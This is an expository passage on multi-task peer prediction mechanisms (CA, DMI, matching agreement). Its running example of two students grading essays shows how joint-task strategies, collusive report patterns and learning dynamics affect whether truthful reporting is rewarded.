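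A grader who knows which two essays form a group in DMI can also gain by comparing her finer impressions of them. Suppose she would honestly pass both. If "pass" were all she had observed, she would have no reason to expect Karl to treat them differently, and any marks she gave would tie at zero on average. But if one essay seems slightly weaker, Karl is slightly more likely to fail it, so she gains by failing it herself. Frongillo explains that because finer impressions break these exact ties, DMI is generally no longer truthful when participants round their impressions to a few answers. In the example above, if Karl honestly uses a pass mark of 0, Ruth can raise her expected payment by about 90% by passing the better essay in each pair and failing the other.

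Frongillo and colleagues propose asking graders for more detail than the instructor needs. Graders choose between low, medium and high, and the instructor pays them by a version of CA with a suitable score matrix. The instructor then converts the three answers into a pass or a fail. In their bell-curve example, this gives the instructor more stable pass marks to choose from than any two-answer mechanism they studied. But to choose the score matrix, the instructor has to know how the graders' impressions are related.

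## Do the guarantees hold when participants see all their tasks at once?

Participants who see all their tasks at once may use joint-task strategies, in which the report on one task depends on the signals from other tasks. A student grading a pile of essays, for example, may start looking for one to fail after passing six in a row. Frongillo gives the example of conference reviewers who avoid rejecting every paper in their batch. Zhang and Schoenebeck (2023), in *Multitask Peer Prediction With Task-dependent Strategies*, mention people who avoid giving the same letter five times in a row on a multiple-choice test, even if they believe it is correct.

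There are a great many joint-task strategies. For pass/fail grading, there are only four consistent strategies without randomness: honesty, swapping the labels, always passing and always failing. With four essays, a joint-task strategy specifies one of 16 possible sets of reports for each of 16 possible sets of judgements, which gives 16¹⁶ strategies, or about 18 billion billion.

### What a random order can do

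Some of these strategies use only the order of the tasks. If Ruth and Karl mark the same four essays in the same order, they can agree to pass the first and third and fail the other two. Their reports then match on every essay, but Ruth's report on one essay matches Karl's report on a different essay only a third of the time. Paying for agreement minus chance agreement gives them 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67, compared with 0.195 for honest grading. The organiser can prevent this by shuffling the essays separately for each student. Ruth's first essay may then be Karl's fourth, and the pattern earns zero on average.

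Shnayder and colleagues use this shuffling to justify looking only at consistent strategies, but their proof has two limits. The first is that it covers only linear mechanisms, whose expected payment is a weighted sum of how often each pair of reports occurs on the same task and on different tasks. CA is linear, so if Ruth swaps her labels on exactly two of the four essays, her average payment is zero, the same as if she had tossed a coin for each essay to decide whether to swap.

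DMI is not linear, because it multiplies results from different essays. If Karl is honest, swapping on exactly two essays earns Ruth −0.013 on average, while tossing a coin for each essay earns zero. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* therefore has to assume consistent strategies.

The other limit applies to linear mechanisms too. In the proof, Ruth can change her strategy from essay to essay, but her report on each one can depend only on her judgement of that essay. The proof doesn't cover a grader who compares the essays.

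### Exaggerating the difference between two essays

Zhang and Schoenebeck showed that Ruth can gain from such comparisons under CA, even if the organiser shuffles the essays and Karl is honest. In their example, both students mark the same two essays. The organiser picks one at random, pays Ruth if her report on it goes with Karl's report on the same essay, and charges her if her report goes with Karl's report on the other. Honesty is still Ruth's best choice when there are two possible answers, but a computer search over random information structures found cases with three answers where it is not.

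The invented table for grades from one to five is also such a case. Suppose one essay seems to Ruth to deserve a 1 and the other a 2. CA's score matrix counts a 2 as going with 1, 2 and 3, and a 3 as going with 2, 3 and 4. For the essay that seems a 2, her options are:

| Ruth's report | Goes with Karl's grade for this essay | Goes with his grade for the other essay | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
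| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.45 | +0.20 |

Ruth does better by reporting a 3. The charge is supposed to cancel agreement by chance, but she has read the other essay and knows that Karl probably gave it a low grade. A 3 is less likely to go with that grade. For the essay that seems to deserve a 1, her best report is the honest one, which earns 0.15. Exaggerating the difference between the two essays therefore raises her average from 0.075 to 0.175.

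The best joint-task strategy earns her an average of 0.36 over all possible pairs of essays, compared with 0.32 for honesty. The advantage shrinks if the organiser draws the second essay from a large pile, because Karl's grades for the rest of the pile are then close to his usual mix.

### Comparing with an essay she has not read

Zhang and Schoenebeck's remedy is to charge Ruth only for agreement with Karl's grade on an essay that she has not marked. They call this the joint-disjoint task framework:

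1. Shuffle each student's essays separately and collect the reports.
2. Pick a joint task at random from the essays that both students marked.
3. Pick a disjoint task at random from those that only Karl marked.
4. Pay Ruth according to her report on the joint task and Karl's reports on both.

To use CA in this framework, the organiser looks up the score for Ruth's and Karl's reports on the joint task, then subtracts the score for Ruth's joint-task report paired with Karl's report on the disjoint task. Ruth now has no special information about the essay used for the subtracted score. For the essay that seems a 2, an honest report earns 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, and reporting a 3 earns 0.65 − 0.60 = 0.05.

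This works for any mechanism based on bonus and penalty tasks. Ruth's judgements of her other essays give her no information about the three reports that determine her payment. Once those judgements are fixed, her strategy for the joint task is just a rule for reporting on that task, and the original mechanism makes honesty the best such rule when Karl is honest. Expected payments under consistent strategies stay the same. To pay Karl in the same way, the organiser also needs an essay that only Ruth marked, so three essays are enough to pay both.

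With the repair, honesty is still a best reply to honesty, but informed truthfulness can fail when participants use joint-task strategies. Suppose Karl has read both essays he is compared on. If he marks only those two and exaggerates the difference between them, as Ruth did above, he raises Ruth's average payment from 0.32 to 0.36, although his own falls to about 0.27.

### The matching agreement mechanism

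Zhang and Schoenebeck's second mechanism, matching agreement, also prevents this. It chooses tasks in the same way but scores reports differently. Given Ruth's report, the organiser works out which of Karl's two reports is more likely to be about the same essay. Ruth earns 1 if it is his report on the joint task, loses 1 if it is his report on the disjoint task, and earns nothing if the two are equally likely.

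Write i for Ruth's report, j for Karl's report on the joint task and k for his report on the disjoint task. The score is the sign of

P(i, j)P(k) − P(i, k)P(j),

where P(j) and P(k) are the frequencies of Karl's answers. The first product is the probability of these three signals if j belongs to the shared essay, and the second is the probability if k does.

With two possible answers, Ruth earns 1 if she agrees with Karl only on the joint task and loses 1 if she agrees with him only on the disjoint one. Honest grading again earns her 0.195 on average.

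No pair of joint-task strategies can beat honesty. To see why, suppose Karl's two essays seemed to him a 1 and a 2, and he doesn't know which of them Ruth also marked. If the essays swapped places, his reports would too, and Ruth's payment would have the opposite sign. Over both cases, the students can gain at most the difference between the cases' probabilities. The score matrix is built so that honest reports earn exactly that difference. In the five-grade example, they earn 0.364 on average, slightly more than Ruth could earn under CA in the same framework with Karl exaggerating. If a student ignores the essays, Ruth's average payment falls to zero.

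### What matching agreement has to learn

CA requires the organiser to know only which pairs of answers occur together more often than by chance, while matching agreement requires a ranking. For example, when Ruth gives a 2, Karl's chance of giving a 2 is 1.75 times its usual level, his chance of giving a 1 is 1.5 times, and his chance of giving a 3 is 1.25 times. CA treats these three increases alike, but the organiser must know their order to use matching agreement.

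An organiser who doesn't know the order can estimate P and Karl's answer frequencies from the reports. Zhang and Schoenebeck proved that a number of tasks of order

n³ · log(1/δ) / ε²

is enough for approximate informed truthfulness against joint-task strategies. This is the same order as Shnayder and colleagues' bound for detail-free CA, although the score now depends on three reports instead of two. Both mechanisms need to learn the same two distributions.

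As in the proof for CA, n² is enough instead of n³. The constants are also similar, 16 here and 9 for CA.

The bound may not hold when there are few essays, because the published mechanism estimates the score matrix from the same essays it pays for, while the proof treats the matrix as fixed when calculating the payment. Students who toss coins could therefore profit from accidental patterns, as they could under CA without the split into two halves. Splitting the essays is also less effective here, because a joint-task strategy can make reports in one half depend on judgements in the other. These gains should become small as the number of essays grows.

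### Evening out grades under DMI

DMI has no penalty tasks, so it does not fit the joint-disjoint framework. Frongillo proved that if the other participants are consistent, honesty under unmodified DMI is a best response among all joint-task strategies, for any number of answers.

The proof for two answers and four essays starts with one group of two essays. Karl passes an essay with probability 0.727 if Ruth would pass it, and 0.333 if she would fail it.

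- If Ruth gives both essays the same mark, the determinant is zero.
- If she passes the first and fails the second, the determinant is +1 if Karl does the same, −1 if he does the reverse, and 0 otherwise. Its average is Karl's probability of passing the first essay minus his probability of passing the second.

If Ruth thinks both essays deserve the same mark, those two probabilities are equal and the average is zero whatever she reports. If she thinks one should pass and the other should fail, reporting honestly gives an average of 0.727 − 0.333 = 0.394, and reversing the marks gives −0.394.

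The payment is the product of two groups' determinants, which are independent of each other once Ruth's judgements are fixed. If her judgements differ within both groups, she earns 0.394² = 0.155 on average by reporting honestly. She earns the same by reversing her marks in both groups, and −0.155 by reversing them in only one. If her judgements are the same within at least one group, her average payment is zero whatever she reports. So no joint-task strategy can do better than honesty. With more participants, Ruth's payment is the sum of one such payment for each peer, and honest reporting maximises the average of each.

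With only four essays, therefore, a student who thinks both essays in a group should pass, but fails one to even out her grades, neither gains nor loses under DMI. In larger groups, she can lose by doing this. Suppose a group has three essays and Ruth thinks two of them should pass. If she fails one of those two, the average determinant for that group falls by half.

With three or more possible answers, further ties arise. In the photograph example, Ruth could answer honestly for one group of three photographs and, for the other, write "monkey" for apes, "leopard" for monkeys and "ape" for leopards. This takes two swaps of labels, and an even number of swaps leaves the determinant unchanged. Frongillo and colleagues found that such ties break when participants' impressions are finer than the answers they can give.

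### Pass, fail, pass, fail

The theorem requires Karl to be consistent, and Frongillo's counterexample shows what can happen if Karl is not. On each of four tasks, two participants see the same signal, which is high or low with equal probability. If both are honest, a group of two tasks has a determinant of 1 when its two signals differ and 0 when they are the same. Each happens half the time, so the average payment is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

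Now both participants ignore their signals and always report high, low, high, low. Both determinants are 1, so they earn 1 every time, four times the honest average, and informed truthfulness fails. Dominant truthfulness also fails, because if only one participant follows the pattern, the other averages zero by being honest and earns 1 by copying it. The same strategy works for any number of possible answers if the participants report all of them in each group.

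Frongillo's version of the mechanism shows everyone the tasks in the same order. Kong's original description gives each participant a separate random order, and answering by the pattern then earns zero on average.

With two answers and four tasks, separate random orders are in fact enough to restore informed truthfulness. Consider the average payment for a given set of Ruth's judgements. If she judges all four essays alike, or three of them alike, the shuffling makes positive and negative payments cancel, whatever rule she uses. That leaves the batches in which she would pass two essays and fail two. There, her strategy multiplies the average payment by some factor:

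| Ruth's strategy when she would pass two and fail two | Factor |
|---|---|
| Report honestly, or swap all the labels | 1 |
| Pass everything, or pass two essays at random | 0 |
| Exchange the marks of one pass and one fail, chosen at random | −½ |

Every other strategy has a factor between −½ and 1. Karl's strategy has a similar factor, so no combination of strategies earns more than honesty. Dominant truthfulness still fails, because if Karl's factor is −½, Ruth earns more from a strategy with a negative factor than from honesty.

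Shuffling works only if the students cannot put the essays in a common order. If both sort them by title and then apply the pattern, they always pass the same two essays. In the counterexample, this earns them 2/3 on average, still well above 1/4.

### Prolonging the questions

A mechanism that sets the number of tasks as it runs gives participants another opportunity. The clearest case is Aznag and colleagues' faster collision estimator. Once both participants have repeated their first answers, it pays Ruth one less than the number of further tasks until she gives her first answer again.

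Suppose Ruth and Karl have both passed their first two essays. If Ruth is honest, she needs 1/0.55 = 1.8 more essays on average to reach her next pass, so she expects to earn 0.8. If she fails the next ten essays without reading them and passes the eleventh, she earns 10.

She doesn't need to read the first two either. If she always passes both, Karl gives them the same mark with probability 0.505. When he does, she can fail two more, pass the next one and collect 2. This strategy averages 1.01, about thirteen times the 0.077 that honest grading earns. If the instructor has scaled the payments so that honest grading just covers reading costs of $0.50 per essay, each extra essay that Ruth fails unread earns her about $17.

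In the slower version of the estimator, the payment does not grow with the number of tasks, so Ruth gains nothing by prolonging the questions.

Stopping DMI early does not create this problem either, because by then the remaining reports cannot change the payment. Any strategy Ruth uses therefore earns the same as it would have on the full batch, and Frongillo's theorem still applies if Karl is consistent.

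### Participants who learn from experience

People may also change their strategies because they are still learning which ones earn more. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) studies two participants who mark one essay per round as pass or fail. In each round, Ruth earns 1 if her report matches Karl's on the same essay, and loses 1 if it matches his report from the round before. This is CA for positively correlated answers. She chooses among the four basic options: honesty, swapping, always passing and always failing.

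A common assumption is that learners have no regret. Ruth's regret is how much more she would have earned by using the best single option in every round. A no-regret learner keeps this amount small relative to the number of rounds. Feng and colleagues proved that for every mechanism whose payments depend on a fixed number of recent rounds, some pair of no-regret learners never settles on honest reporting.

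Under CA, for example, if both students report "pass" in odd rounds and "fail" in even ones, their reports always match on the current essay and never match across rounds, so each student earns 1 per round. Against Karl's alternating reports, each of Ruth's four fixed options would have averaged about zero, so she has no regret.

Feng and colleagues therefore consider a narrower family, in which a learner's choice depends only on the total that each option would have earned so far. The rule for turning these totals into probabilities stays the same in every round and must satisfy three conditions:

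- It treats the options alike, so their names do not matter.
- An option with a higher total is at least as likely to be chosen as one with a lower total.
- As one option's lead over all the others grows without limit, its probability approaches 1.

The family includes multiplicative weights, where an option's probability grows exponentially with its total, and follow-the-perturbed-leader, where the learner adds random noise to the totals and picks the highest. It also includes picking the option with the highest total without adding noise, which does not guarantee low regret in general.

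If both participants use rules from this family, then under CA, with probability 1, they end up either both answering honestly or both swapping their labels, permanently in each case. To tell these outcomes apart, the organiser must know which answer is more common.

The proof tracks the totals. The total for always passing stays between −1 and 1, because the gain in one round cancels the loss in the next. The totals for honesty and swapping always add up to zero, so one rises as the other falls. If Ruth favours honesty while Karl favours swapping, both lose money on average and their leads shrink. Eventually, chance gives both students a lead for the same option. Once those leads are large, each student's choice increases the other's lead, and with positive probability neither ever switches away from that option. If they do switch, the process repeats until both stay with the same option.

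The theorem also requires each kind of agreement to be more likely than each kind of disagreement. Ruth and Karl satisfy this, since their two kinds of agreement have probabilities 0.40 and 0.30, and each kind of disagreement has probability 0.15. The two buyers who rated a product do not, although their experiences are positively related. The probability that both have a bad experience is 0.16, which is lower than the 0.19 probability that the first has a good experience and the second a bad one.

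Feng and colleagues simulated each learning rule in 400 runs of 800 rounds, and all the rules converged. One of these rules was outside the family. It picks the best option so far but experiments at random, less and less often.

The learners in this model know more than most students would. To work out what each option would have earned, Ruth must see Karl's past reports and know her own honest judgement of every essay, including those she passed automatically. The model therefore does not cover students who stop reading to save effort. Feng and colleagues leave open whether any mechanism can guarantee convergence when there are more than two answers.
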